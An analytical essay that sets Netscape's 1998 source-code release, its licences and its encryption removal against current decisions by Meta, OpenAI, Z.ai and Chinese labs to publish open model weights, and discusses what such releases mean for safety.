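# Netscape's 1998 source release and the Mozilla rewrite, and what they suggest about releasing frontier model weights

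## Netscape, Mozilla and open-weight models: the background

Netscape Communications, a software company in Mountain View, California, made one of the first widely used web browsers. On March 31, 1998, while it was losing the browser market to Microsoft, it published the source code of Communicator, its suite of browser, mail and other tools. A public project called Mozilla took charge of the code. Seven months later the project dropped much of that code and began to rebuild the browser around a new engine, Gecko. The rebuild took years, and by 2002 well over 90 per cent of internet users were browsing with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, according to Mozilla's own short history.

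AI developers now face what looks like a similar decision about whether to let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In the letter that opens *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that one company once tried to own the front door to the web and that the same play is running again "one layer up". His comparison concerns control of a market. The browser's history bears less directly on whether publishing weights leaves a developer better or worse able to keep its own product from doing harm.

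### The browser and its dates

A web page reaches a computer as text written in HTML, a language whose tags mark features such as headings and links. A browser fetches that text, and its layout engine turns it into the page a person sees. *Gecko Changes Everything*, published when the new engine came out, calls the layout engine "the code that draws the HTML document on your screen." A company can replace the engine while keeping much of the rest of the browser, such as the menus, bookmarks and address bar. The engine is also an exposed part of the program, because it has to process whatever text an unfamiliar website sends. In *The Mozilla Project*, an insider's history, Mitchell Baker, who became the Mozilla Foundation's first president, explains that a browser has to be open to the content of the web, but not too open.

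Programmers write a browser as source code, which is text that people can read, change and rebuild. A program called a compiler translates this text into a form that a computer can run. Until 1998, Netscape's users received only the translated form, which is very hard for people to understand.

Mozilla's *Timeline* supplies most of the dates that matter:

- January 22, 1998: Netscape announces that its browser is now free of charge and that it will publish the source code of the next version, Communicator 5.0. Baker has reposted the press release, which carries this date. Hamerly, Paquin and Walton (1999), in *Freeing the Source*, another insider account, give January 23.
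- March 31, 1998: Netscape posts the source code. Netscape (1998) described it as an early snapshot of version 5.0, so it was not the code of the finished product that people were using.
- October 26, 1998: Mozilla moves to Gecko. Eich (1998), in *development roadmap*, retires the old layout code and keeps most of the modules behind it.
- November 24, 1998: America Online (AOL) agrees to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion in stock, as CNNfn's *AOL, Netscape tie knot* (1998) reported that day. The purchase closes on March 17, 1999.
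- November 14, 2000: Netscape 6 appears, the first Netscape product built on the open code. The company had skipped version 5.0 and dropped the Communicator name, Computerworld noted.
- June 5, 2002: Mozilla 1.0 appears. Mozilla (2002) aimed it at developers more than at the public.
- July 15, 2003: AOL closes the Netscape browser division and lays off or reassigns most of the team, as Bishop (2003), in *status update*, recorded that week. On the same day Mozilla (2003) announced the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, with $2 million pledged by AOL over two years. (Baker dates the launch to July 14.)
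- November 9, 2004: the Foundation releases Firefox 1.0, a browser on its own without the rest of the suite, for Windows, Mac and Linux, as Mozilla's *Open Source Software Driving Innovations in Web Experience* (2004) announced.

That list includes two separate decisions. Netscape's management chose to publish the code. Almost seven months later, the project abandoned the old layout engine, and Brendan Eich, its technical head, cited the judgment of the programmers in charge of each module, the wishes of people who made web pages, and his own view. Netscape could have published the code and kept patching it, or rewritten the browser privately, so the years the rewrite took can't simply be blamed on publishing the code.

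### Why a weight is not a line of code

A language model takes in text and calculates, through a long series of multiplications and additions, which piece of text is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training program, not a person, sets them by adjusting them a little at a time, over enormous amounts of text, until the predictions improve. Running the model also takes some ordinary code, which a programmer can read, but whether a model is polite or abusive, well informed or ignorant, depends on the weights, because that code is much the same in each case.

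A small example shows what this does to repair. Suppose a browser's source code contains this line:

`if (port <= 65536) connect(port);`

A port is a number that can follow a web address. The highest valid port is 65535, but the line also allows 65536. A programmer can find this error by reading the code. She changes the last digit from 6 to 5, rebuilds the program and checks that the browser now rejects port 65536. Other ports work as before, which she can confirm by looking up what else depends on the line.

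If a model puts the Eiffel Tower in the wrong city, the numbers responsible are somewhere among its billions of weights, but they are unlabelled and look like 0.0173 or -0.2081. A weight's size is not a reliable guide to its importance either. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested an earlier finding, that a few individual weights are critical to some models, by setting such weights to zero in several model families. The finding held for the OLMo models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing the largest weights did no harm, even though they were larger than those of OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83).

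Researchers do have methods for changing a single fact in a model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested several on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They worked in the opposite direction from a repair, overwriting true facts with false ones, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in New York. The method they studied most closely, ROME, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table: an internal pattern *k*, standing for a subject, goes in, and a pattern *v*, carrying what the model associates with that subject, comes out. ROME first searches for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "New York". It then replaces the layer's table of weights *W* with a new table *Ŵ* that meets two conditions:

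- *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*, where *k*\* is the pattern for the Eiffel Tower;
- *Ŵk* ≈ *Wk* for every other subject.

In principle, that repair changes one entry and leaves the others nearly alone. Across 1,683 factual statements, the edited model rated the planted answer above the true one 99.9 per cent of the time. The edit hardly affected answers about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre, when the researchers asked those questions alone, but it caused errors when the edited subject appeared in the prompt. On other questions about the same subject, the model preferred the true answer to the planted one in 79.7 per cent of cases before the edit and 11.9 per cent afterwards. The edited model tended to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". It also tended to place the Pyramids in New York.

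GPT-J is an old and small model, and Wang and colleagues later devised a remedy that removed much of the damage in five models of up to 20 billion weights while barely weakening the edit. Still, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested leading editing methods under realistic conditions and found them of limited use in practice. The other way to change a model is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. It can change a great deal, but it too alters many weights at once, and the developer has to test the result to learn what else has changed.

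So a flaw in a model can be repaired, but the developer can't look at a change beforehand and see roughly how far its effects reach, as a programmer can. Programmers also lose this ability when the source code is bad. Baker recalls that Netscape's inherited code had been patched repeatedly, and that work on it came to resemble remodelling a house, where fixing one problem leads to another.

### Open weights and open source

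Most people use closed models, such as Claude or GPT, through servers that the developer or its partners run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the main open-weight families. In the ranking that Mozilla's report uses, the four strongest models on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. The report puts the open-closed gap, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, at about four months.

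"Open source" is an older and stricter term. It describes software whose source anyone may use, study, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition, which requires developers to supply the source in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative applied the same test to AI and concluded that code alone would not pass it. It therefore requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That information includes where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe them.

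Very few well-known releases come close to this. Mozilla's report examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. (The ten-point definition printed beside the count is the older one for software, which doesn't mention training data; the requirement comes from the AI definition.) The sixteen don't include every open release. Lambert names several models released with weights, data and code, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and Krikorian's letter mentions a Swiss public consortium that did the same. NVIDIA has released much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models.

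No single part of a model does everything that source code does for a browser. Programmers read, change and rebuild a browser from its source code. A model can be run and changed using its weights, but rebuilding it requires the training data and code, and nothing yet lets people read it the way they read source code. The Open Source Initiative holds that training data are not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the data. They mostly work from the weights. Netscape let outsiders read, change and rebuild the code it published. An open-weight release lets them run and change the model, but the Open Source Initiative argues that without the other abilities, their contributions tend to stop at superficial fine-tuning.

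### What "safety position" means

A developer's safety position is how well it can find flaws in its product, fix them, limit misuse, and fund and take responsibility for that work.

Finding flaws means learning, preferably before an attacker does, that a certain web page can take over the browser or that a certain prompt gets a model to explain how to make a poison. Fixing them means producing a better version and getting it to the people who run the old one. Limiting misuse was a small concern for a browser maker but is a large one for an AI developer, which relies on safeguards (training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks). The case against a release on misuse grounds depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

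Funding and accountability are easy to forget because they aren't technical. Somebody has to employ the people who read the bug reports, and somebody has to take responsibility for their mistakes. The Mozilla Foundation started with a pledge from AOL, other donations and a plan for ten employees. Open-weight models also have a money problem. In the summer of 2026, Mozilla reported that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but 4 per cent of the revenue.

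A release can help with one of the four and hurt another. For example, outsiders might find more flaws in a published product, but its developer might lose the power to make anyone install the fixes. A single verdict on "openness" would then leave out most of what happened.

Netscape was worried about commercial survival and was not weighing any of this. In its January announcement, it presented free source code as a way to speed up development and win customers for its server software and website. The word "security" appears neither there nor in the March press release, and in neither document did Netscape assess whether publishing Communicator's source would make users safer. Evidence on that question has to come from what happened afterwards, including how flaws were found and fixed, whether the code was misused, and where the money went.

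## Why Netscape released its source code and why AI developers release weights

Netscape made its browser free because it could no longer charge much for it. The Independent's *Give the source code away* (1998) noted that Microsoft had been giving private users Internet Explorer for free for more than a year and a half. Netscape announced its plans on January 22, 1998. That day, CNNfn's *Netscape frees up browser* reported that the company's share of the browser market had fallen steeply, to around 60 per cent, and that it might cut up to 400 jobs.

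Netscape's own account was less gloomy. In a press release that Baker reposted in *Anyone remember this?* (2008), Netscape reported that stand-alone browser sales made up about 45 per cent of revenue in the last quarter of 1996, 18 per cent in the third quarter of 1997 and, on preliminary results, 13 per cent in the fourth. It called this a successful shift towards business software and its website. The percentages can't show whether the shift succeeded, because the browser's share falls both when browser sales shrink and when other revenue grows. Netscape gave no overall market share, but it counted 68 million users and claimed about 90 per cent of the education market, where its software was already free. It presented the education figure as a sign that people chose Netscape when price was no obstacle.

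Netscape was losing ground but still led the market with a 60 per cent share, which makes it an awkward comparison for AI developers who publish weights while trying to catch up.

### Giving away one product to sell another

Two products are complements if people use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheaper petrol, for instance, helps sell cars. Netscape wanted its browser to help sell SuiteSpot, the software that companies used to run their web servers, and to bring visitors to Netcenter, its website, where it planned to add paid services. In his lecture on open models, Lambert lists the same strategy among the reasons people support open AI, saying that big companies want to "commoditize their complements", meaning they want to make whatever people use alongside their main product cheap and plentiful.

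Netscape's revenue figures show why the plan had become affordable. If a company gives up a browser that brings in a fraction *b* of its revenue, sales of its other products have to grow by *b*/(1 − *b*) to replace that revenue. With *b* at 0.13, they have to grow by about 15 per cent. A year earlier, with *b* at 0.45, they would have had to grow by about 82 per cent. This rough estimate ignores costs and overstates the loss, since browser revenue was already shrinking and Netscape went on selling a corporate edition. But Netscape also cut the price of that edition from $79 to $29, and Kathryn Hale, an analyst at the research firm Dataquest, told CNNfn that the cuts were "a huge revenue hit" that server sales would have to make up.

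The plan also had a weakness. A browser can open pages from any company's server, so another Netscape user did not automatically mean another SuiteSpot sale. Netscape was counting on its popularity to spread its brand and preferred technical standards to the companies that bought servers.

None of this required Netscape to publish its source code. Microsoft also gave its browser away but kept the code secret, so Netscape's decision to release its source needs a separate explanation.

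### Frank Hecker's business case

Frank Hecker was technical director of the Netscape group that sold to the US government. As he told Suárez-Potts in *Frank Hecker* (2001), government customers often wanted features that commercial customers did not, and only Netscape's own engineers could add them. Netscape programmer Jamie Zawinski and others had already proposed on internal message boards that the company publish its source code. Hecker liked the idea but thought nothing would happen until senior managers liked it too, so he wrote them a business case.

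Hecker (1997), in *Netscape Source Code as Netscape Product*, started from the company's shortage of people and money. Microsoft could match any feature Netscape added and spend far more doing it. Hecker credited Netscape's earlier decision to let anyone download its browser with at least a year's lead in the market, and he proposed doing the same with source code. Customers who had the source could fix bugs Netscape wouldn't fix, and maintain the product if Netscape dropped it or went out of business. Consultants and other software companies could build on the code, and some of their improvements would come back to Netscape.

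As evidence that outsiders would do useful work, Hecker cited "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", the programmer Eric Raymond's essay on the lessons of Linux, an operating system built by a loose network of volunteers. Raymond claimed that a developer who works alone will fall behind one who gets hundreds of people to spot bugs and suggest improvements. Hecker told his readers to replace "developer" with "software company", and called the result a basic theme of his paper. He thought this approach might be the only way to compete with Microsoft on a smaller budget. But he warned that there was no "free lunch". Netscape would have to supply code that already did something outsiders cared about, put their fixes into frequent releases, and choose team leaders who could persuade people they couldn't give orders to.

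Hale thought Microsoft could never publish source code, but Hecker wrote that it might publish its own, or take Netscape's, improve it and give the result away. He expected either course to hurt Microsoft, whose business depended on selling new versions of Windows, but he acknowledged that his plan could not "even guarantee Netscape's survival".

Hecker wanted anyone to be able to download the source, with companies paying per user once they built something from it. If a reseller sold an ordinary Netscape component for *X*, it might sell a customised version for 1.3*X*, and Netscape would collect the extra 0.3*X*, less the reseller's discount. Hobbyists and universities would pay nothing. In January 1998 Netscape instead promised to license the source for free and looked for income elsewhere.

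The 1998 press releases do not mention security, but Hecker made a short safety argument for the release before the company decided on it. He said that customers could look for security flaws in the code. He also answered the objection that the code might contain things that "reflect badly on us", such as security flaws and rude comments by programmers. He argued that Netscape should want people to see its flaws, because better code and a reputation for taking security seriously were worth some embarrassment. He did not discuss attackers reading the same code, and he treated flaws mainly as a problem of quality and public image.

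Netscape spent months debating whether to make the browser free, according to Hamerly and colleagues, but took only about 24 hours to decide to release its source code. The idea was already circulating by then, and executives were discussing Hecker's paper. According to *Two Bits*, a history of free software, Zawinski could show that sharing code was efficient engineering but not that it was a sensible business plan, and Hecker's paper supplied the business case. Hecker gave most of the credit to Eric Hahn, the chief technology officer, who had lobbied the other executives. Hecker told Suárez-Potts that Raymond's essay had mattered mainly as outside support for ideas people at Netscape already held.

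Netscape may have had more than one motive. *Two Bits* notes that the release could look like a repeat of the original giveaway or a last attempt to beat Microsoft, and that many programmers saw it as an attempt to win back their respect, or even to do the right thing. A company of that size could easily have had people who believed each of these.

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Netscape's story suggests that companies make their technology open when they are losing to competitors. Meta is a good test of this because it has changed direction more than once on whether to release its model weights.

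Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Llama set Meta apart from its competitors and gave it influence over what other developers built, while those competitors earned more by selling access to closed models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter calling open source AI "the path forward", though "open-weight" would be a more accurate term for Meta's models. According to the summary in remio's *Meta's First Closed-Source AI Model Arrives*, he argued that closed AI concentrates power dangerously and that open models spread it.

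A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious, saying Meta needed to be careful about what it released because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Llama was also struggling by then. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception as "middling" among users and in independent rankings.

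On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Independent tests showed the model closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, and remio put it fourth in one widely used ranking. Meta therefore withheld its weights while it was behind, although the rule predicts that a developer in that position will release them.

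In July Meta began selling access to a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, through its own service for a fraction of what close rivals charged. *Meta Sparks A Price War* recounts that Zuckerberg presented the low price as an attack on those rivals' business. Meta could undercut its competitors without releasing the model's weights, just as Microsoft had undercut Netscape without releasing Internet Explorer's source code.

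Then, on August 10, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, in the coming weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason for the pause, saying that Meta could resume releasing "some open source models" now that its new laboratory was up and running (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Nolan thought the company might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short, and to reassure investors. Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) also noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals with closed models.

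There was also a market to win. Neil Shah, of the research firm Counterpoint, said there was "insatiable demand" for open-weight models from outside China (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*).

Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September 2 Meta had released a better model, Muse Spark 1.3, and had not decided whether to publish its weights, but still planned to publish those of 1.2. Meta published the weights on October 15, about nine weeks after promising them (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Three days earlier, it had announced two stronger models, which it offers only through its own services (*Muse Wonder*, 2026).

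Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, compared the two releases that week. On standard benchmarks, he placed the closed Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model by a wide margin, but it trailed the best Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks it is most likely Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced, with extra safety training.

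Meta's decisions therefore don't fit "developers open when they are behind" well as a rule about companies. Meta closed its best model when it was trying to catch up, and it published the weights of a large model again in the same week it reached the leading group. The rule works better for individual models. The model Meta published was no longer its best, and customers could match or beat it with a free Chinese download, so Meta probably gave up little revenue by publishing it. One company's decisions over three and a half years can't prove this, and the new laboratory may simply have needed time, as Zuckerberg said.

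Netscape took a larger risk than Meta because it published the code from which it meant to build its next product, and it needed outsiders to improve that product. Meta can sell Muse Wonder even if nobody improves Muse Spark Open. Meta's terms also look more like Hecker's plan than what Netscape did, because many developers can use the model free while large companies need a separate commercial licence.

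### OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories

OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models closed for years when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Lambert's timeline lists several other open-weight releases earlier that year: DeepSeek's R1 in January, Alibaba's Qwen3 family in April, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 in July. Competition from these free models may have prompted OpenAI's release, but the order of events can't establish that. OpenAI was not a struggling company, and it kept selling its most advanced models as closed products. The release of gpt-oss therefore fits the narrower rule about individual models, as do xAI's releases of older models it had already replaced.

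The Chinese laboratories fit the original rule better. Their models trail the best closed American ones, and the models they publish are strong. Before Muse Spark Open and one other American release in October 2026, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

AI developers appear to release weights for different reasons. DeepSeek lets anyone use and resell its models with hardly any conditions, so it can't be relying on licence fees. Moonshot requires larger businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Lambert explains that developers use terms like these to get a share of the revenue when other companies run their models for paying customers. Moonshot, at least, publishes the weights partly to find distributors.

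### What the motive says about safety

A company can publish weights to make money and still publish a reasonably safe model, so Zuckerberg's commercial reason for releasing Muse Spark Open doesn't mean the release was dangerous. Meta gave the model additional safety training before the release and reports that it met the thresholds Meta's own framework sets for the most severe risks. Outsiders can download the model and test how well that training holds, and their results won't depend on Meta's motive.

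OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of releasing weights also suit their business, because both companies earn money by selling access to closed models, whose weights nobody else has. Zuckerberg's caution in July 2025 suited Meta's business too, since within a year Meta was selling access to a closed model of its own, though he may have been sincere. Most arguments on both sides serve someone's commercial interest, so that interest alone is not enough reason to dismiss them.

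Motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do later. A developer that publishes weights to win customers has a reason to maintain them for as long as they do. Meta changed course twice between April and October 2026, and it could change again. If it does, it can stop paying for safety work on Muse Spark Open, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded. Axios reported that an independent board would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. If the board is willing to refuse a release, Meta's decisions to publish could depend less on its commercial needs at the time. The board would not pay for maintenance after a release.

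A commercial motive also affects which questions people ask before a release. Hecker's paper answered a long list of objections, most of them about lost revenue, competitors, suppliers or the burden on Netscape's staff. That was natural in a document meant to persuade executives, and a browser maker in 1997 had less reason to worry about misuse than an AI developer has now. But a company that publishes for business reasons needs someone whose job is to ask questions outside the business case, such as how the release could be misused.

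### Reasons other than money

Some people want open models for reasons mostly unrelated to any company's revenue. Lambert, who has helped build fully open models, argues that openness is the foundation of education and scientific progress, and that it helps safety in the long run. The researchers who edited facts in GPT-J, for example, couldn't have done so through a chat window. This is a good reason to publish some capable models along with their data and code, but a weaker one for publishing the strongest models. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that is a year or two old, though they may miss problems that appear only in more capable systems.

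The other main argument is about power. Lambert asks how we can trust one group to govern this technology safely. Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* argues that we can't. It proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety", on the grounds that hoping for an all-powerful institution to look after everyone has not led to safe outcomes in the past. On this view, the owner of a closed model may become too powerful for anyone to correct, and no safety test of the model will reveal that danger.

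I think that is a serious worry, and people can share it without trusting Meta. The full headline of Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also calls him the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. But the argument depends on people being able to use AI to check one another. That seems plausible for persuasion or business, where each side can use a model to respond to the other, but much less plausible for a biological weapon, because a thousand well-meaning people with the same model may not be able to undo what one person has released. How much a particular set of weights would help that person is a question about marginal risk, which we can't settle by appealing to a general preference for spreading power.

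Meta's conduct also falls short of the principle. If safety comes from a balance of power, control matters most for the strongest models, and Meta runs Muse Wonder on its own servers. The model people gained in October is weaker, though Meta can't take it away from them.

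## What was removed before release, and what licences and laws allowed

Netscape announced the source release in January 1998 and had just under ten weeks, until March 31, to make Communicator's code legal to publish. Other companies owned parts of the code, and US law restricted the export of its encryption. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, by contrast, Meta could train the model further and test the result, but it couldn't go through the weights and remove the parts it didn't want to publish.

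### Ten weeks of cutting

Communicator contained more than 75 modules from other companies, according to Hamerly and colleagues. A module is a part of a program that does one job, such as displaying pictures. Netscape sent people to every owner, who could let Netscape publish the module's source code, let it ship the module in compiled form only, or have the module removed or replaced. Many of the contracts were unique and ran for different lengths of time, so no single deal suited every owner. Owners had until February 24 to agree, and Netscape eventually cut some code.

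Netscape also had to remove Java, a proprietary programming language. Three engineers did this work, which the company called a "Java-ectomy". Java was tightly integrated with the rest of the program, and they had until March 15 to produce a browser that would compile and run without it, which left two weeks for testing before the release. Other teams went through the modules and edited the comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another in the code. Netscape tracked all these jobs as bugs in its internal bug-reporting system.

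Most of the people removing code for the release had been building the next version of the browser, and they dropped that work entirely. Netscape was already short of engineers, and the removal took up much of the winter. The missing code later put off some volunteers.

Netscape also expected to miss some of what it meant to remove, so its licence provided that a Netscape logo left in the code by accident gave nobody the right to use the trademark. Mozilla's *Annotations to the Netscape Public License* describes this clause as "designed to protect us from our screw ups, not to screw you up."

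### Encryption goes out and comes back

Netscape had invented SSL, the system that encrypted data such as credit card numbers on their way to online shops, so that only someone with the right key could read them. Before the release, the company had to remove the encryption code and every "hook", meaning every place where the rest of the browser called that code. One team's only job was to manage compliance and stay in constant contact with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service.

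Netscape had to remove the hooks because of how the export rules defined encryption software. Hecker's *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (2000) explains that the definition included any program "specially designed or modified" to use encryption software. A browser with an interface designed for an encryption library therefore counted even if the library was missing, though a general-purpose interface that happened to accept such a library presumably did not.

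Netscape could export a compiled browser with weak encryption. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key would have taken the same machine 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or more than 5,000 years. The government allowed 40-bit keys in mass-market software and later 56-bit ones, while users were coming to expect 128-bit ones.

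A limit like that is useless in source code, because anyone can change the number and rebuild the program. Hecker concluded that there was essentially no legal way to export encryption source code electronically, except to Canada. Exporting the same code in a printed book was legal. Safety training has a weakness similar to that of the key limit, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

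Accounts differ on why Netscape removed the encryption. Mozilla's *Open Source FAQ* cites government regulations, while Glave (1998), in *Aussies Out to Give Mozilla Crypto Punch*, cites Netscape's licence from RSA Data Security, which owned a widely used encryption method. Both were obstacles. RSA's patent still delayed the work when the export rules loosened in 2000.

Glave reported that ten programmers, the Mozilla Crypto Group, announced the day before the release that they would put strong encryption back. They worked in Australia without American help, so the US export rules did not apply to them, and two of them had already written a free version of SSL. They had it running in Netscape's code almost overnight and called the result Cryptozilla. "The export policies assume that foreigners can't program," said Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP.

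On January 14, 2000, the US government began allowing developers to post open-source encryption code online for anyone to download, provided they notified the government. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials couldn't ignore, but they also credit open source. If a program is exported without encryption, foreign programmers can add it far more easily when they have the source.

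The courts never settled whether publishing encryption code online is protected as free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to do so and won twice. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, never reheard it, and declared it moot once the new rules were out. Anyone defending the publication of weights on the same grounds would have no final ruling to rely on, and might find the argument harder to make because people can't read weights as they can read code.

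The official cryptographic code came back slowly. An alliance of Netscape and Sun Microsystems published most of it on February 11, 2000, according to Hecker's *Mozilla Crypto FAQ* (2000). His slides from that July, *Open Source Crypto and Mozilla*, give January instead. RSA gave up its patent on September 6, two weeks before the patent expired, and Hecker expected a complete library in October, two and a half years after the source release. Mozilla now treats Firefox as public software outside the export regulations, according to its *United States Export Control Information*.

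The law required Netscape to remove encryption from its source code before release. Netscape removed all of it, which was bad for users' safety and did little to keep encryption from foreigners, who already had their own.

### The two Netscape licences

Source code is copyrighted, so nobody may alter it without the owner's permission, and a licence sets the terms of that permission. Netscape first considered existing licences. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code to publish the whole program's source on the same terms. Netscape had no right to do that with other companies' components, and it didn't want to do it with its server software, which shared some code with Communicator. The BSD licence requires little more than credit, and Netscape feared that companies would use its code and contribute nothing in return.

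Netscape therefore wrote the Netscape Public License (NPL), whose terms applied file by file. Anyone who changed Netscape's files and distributed the resulting program had to publish those changes, but they could put new features in separate files, keep those files secret and sell them. For example, a company that added a video player in new files would have had to publish only the few lines in Netscape's files that connected to it.

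Netscape posted a draft of the licence on March 5 and asked for comments. Mozilla's *Netscape Public License FAQ* counts nearly a thousand posts in reply. Most of the anger was about rights Netscape kept for itself. It could use outsiders' changes in its other products without publishing the source, license the code to other companies on different terms, and revise the licence. Netscape said it needed these rights for its server products and for contracts it had already signed. In *On the Netscape Public License*, Richard Stallman (1998), who founded the free software movement, granted that the special rights took no particular freedom away from anyone, but he thought they turned volunteers into contributors to a proprietary product.

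On March 11 Jamie Zawinski told the newsgroup that Netscape had understood how much people hated that part of the draft. In the revision of March 21, Netscape kept its special rights over the original files and any changes to them, but it added a second licence, the Mozilla Public License, which programmers could use for new files. The second licence was identical to the first except that it left out those rights. Hamerly and colleagues recall people marvelling that Netscape had listened when they called the draft awful.

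The revision didn't solve another problem, which Stallman considered more serious: nobody could legally combine Netscape's code with GPL code in one program. Mozilla eventually solved this by offering its code under a choice of three licences, including the GPL. It had to ask outside contributors for permission, as Mozilla explains in its relicensing FAQ. For code still under the NPL, the Mozilla Foundation used the right to relicense that it had inherited from Netscape. People had protested against that right in 1998, but it made the change much easier.

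Both licences were about sharing improvements. Neither restricted what people could use the browser for, and Netscape promised that later versions would not take away rights people already had.

### What a developer can cut from a model

A developer can release a model's weights without the training data, the training code, the filters that screen questions and answers, or the checks on who has an account. Leaving out the data mostly inconveniences researchers, but the filters and account checks are safeguards, and people who download the model don't have to replace them.

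Knowledge and skills are much harder to leave out. Netscape's engineers could find the encryption files, search for every call to them, delete both and check that the browser still ran. Muse Spark Open has no separate file that holds its knowledge of chemistry. Meta reports that the model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Training determines what each group of weights does, but it doesn't sort the groups neatly by subject, so deleting a group would not reliably remove one subject and spare the others.

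Skills can also appear without anyone planning them. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, made GLM-5.3 by further training the model underneath GLM-5.2, with large gains in coding. In *GLM-5.3*, its page on the model, Z.ai reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The new model scored more than twice as high as the old one on tests of exploitation, or turning a software flaw into a working attack. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack it, so Z.ai had no obvious way to remove the model's ability to find flaws for attacks while keeping its ability to find them for repair.

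Z.ai instead delayed the release, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such an evaluation can persuade a company to wait, train the model further or keep it closed. But if the testers miss a dangerous skill, a licence clause can't make up for it the way Netscape's did for a forgotten logo.

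Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but only before training, long before anyone prepares a release. Extra safety training, like Meta's for Muse Spark Open, teaches a model to refuse certain requests but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Some researchers are trying to train models so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in weights they can later delete. If that worked well on large models, a developer could remove the knowledge before release, much as Netscape removed code.

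Ownership raises the same difficulty. Netscape could negotiate with the owner of each outside module and remove the code of any that refused. The text used to train a large model has too many owners to negotiate with individually. If one of them objects after training, the developer can't remove that owner's work from the weights and would have to retrain the model without it.

### The terms on four open-weight models

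Lambert sorts open-weight licences into permissive ones, which let people do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice, and custom ones, which add conditions and do not count as open source. Of the four models below, only gpt-oss has a standard permissive licence. The Kimi terms come from the licence itself, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*. The GLM terms come from noze's *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on that release, and the terms for the other two models come from Lambert.

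| Model | Conditions for large companies | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | None; Apache 2.0 licence | None in the licence |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Companies that host models for others and take in over $10 billion a year must pass a Z.ai security review | No others added |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Companies that host models for others and take in over $20 million a year need a separate agreement; very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" | Users must obey the law |
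| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Separate agreement above $20 million for companies that host the model; "Built with Muse" label | Acceptable-use policy |

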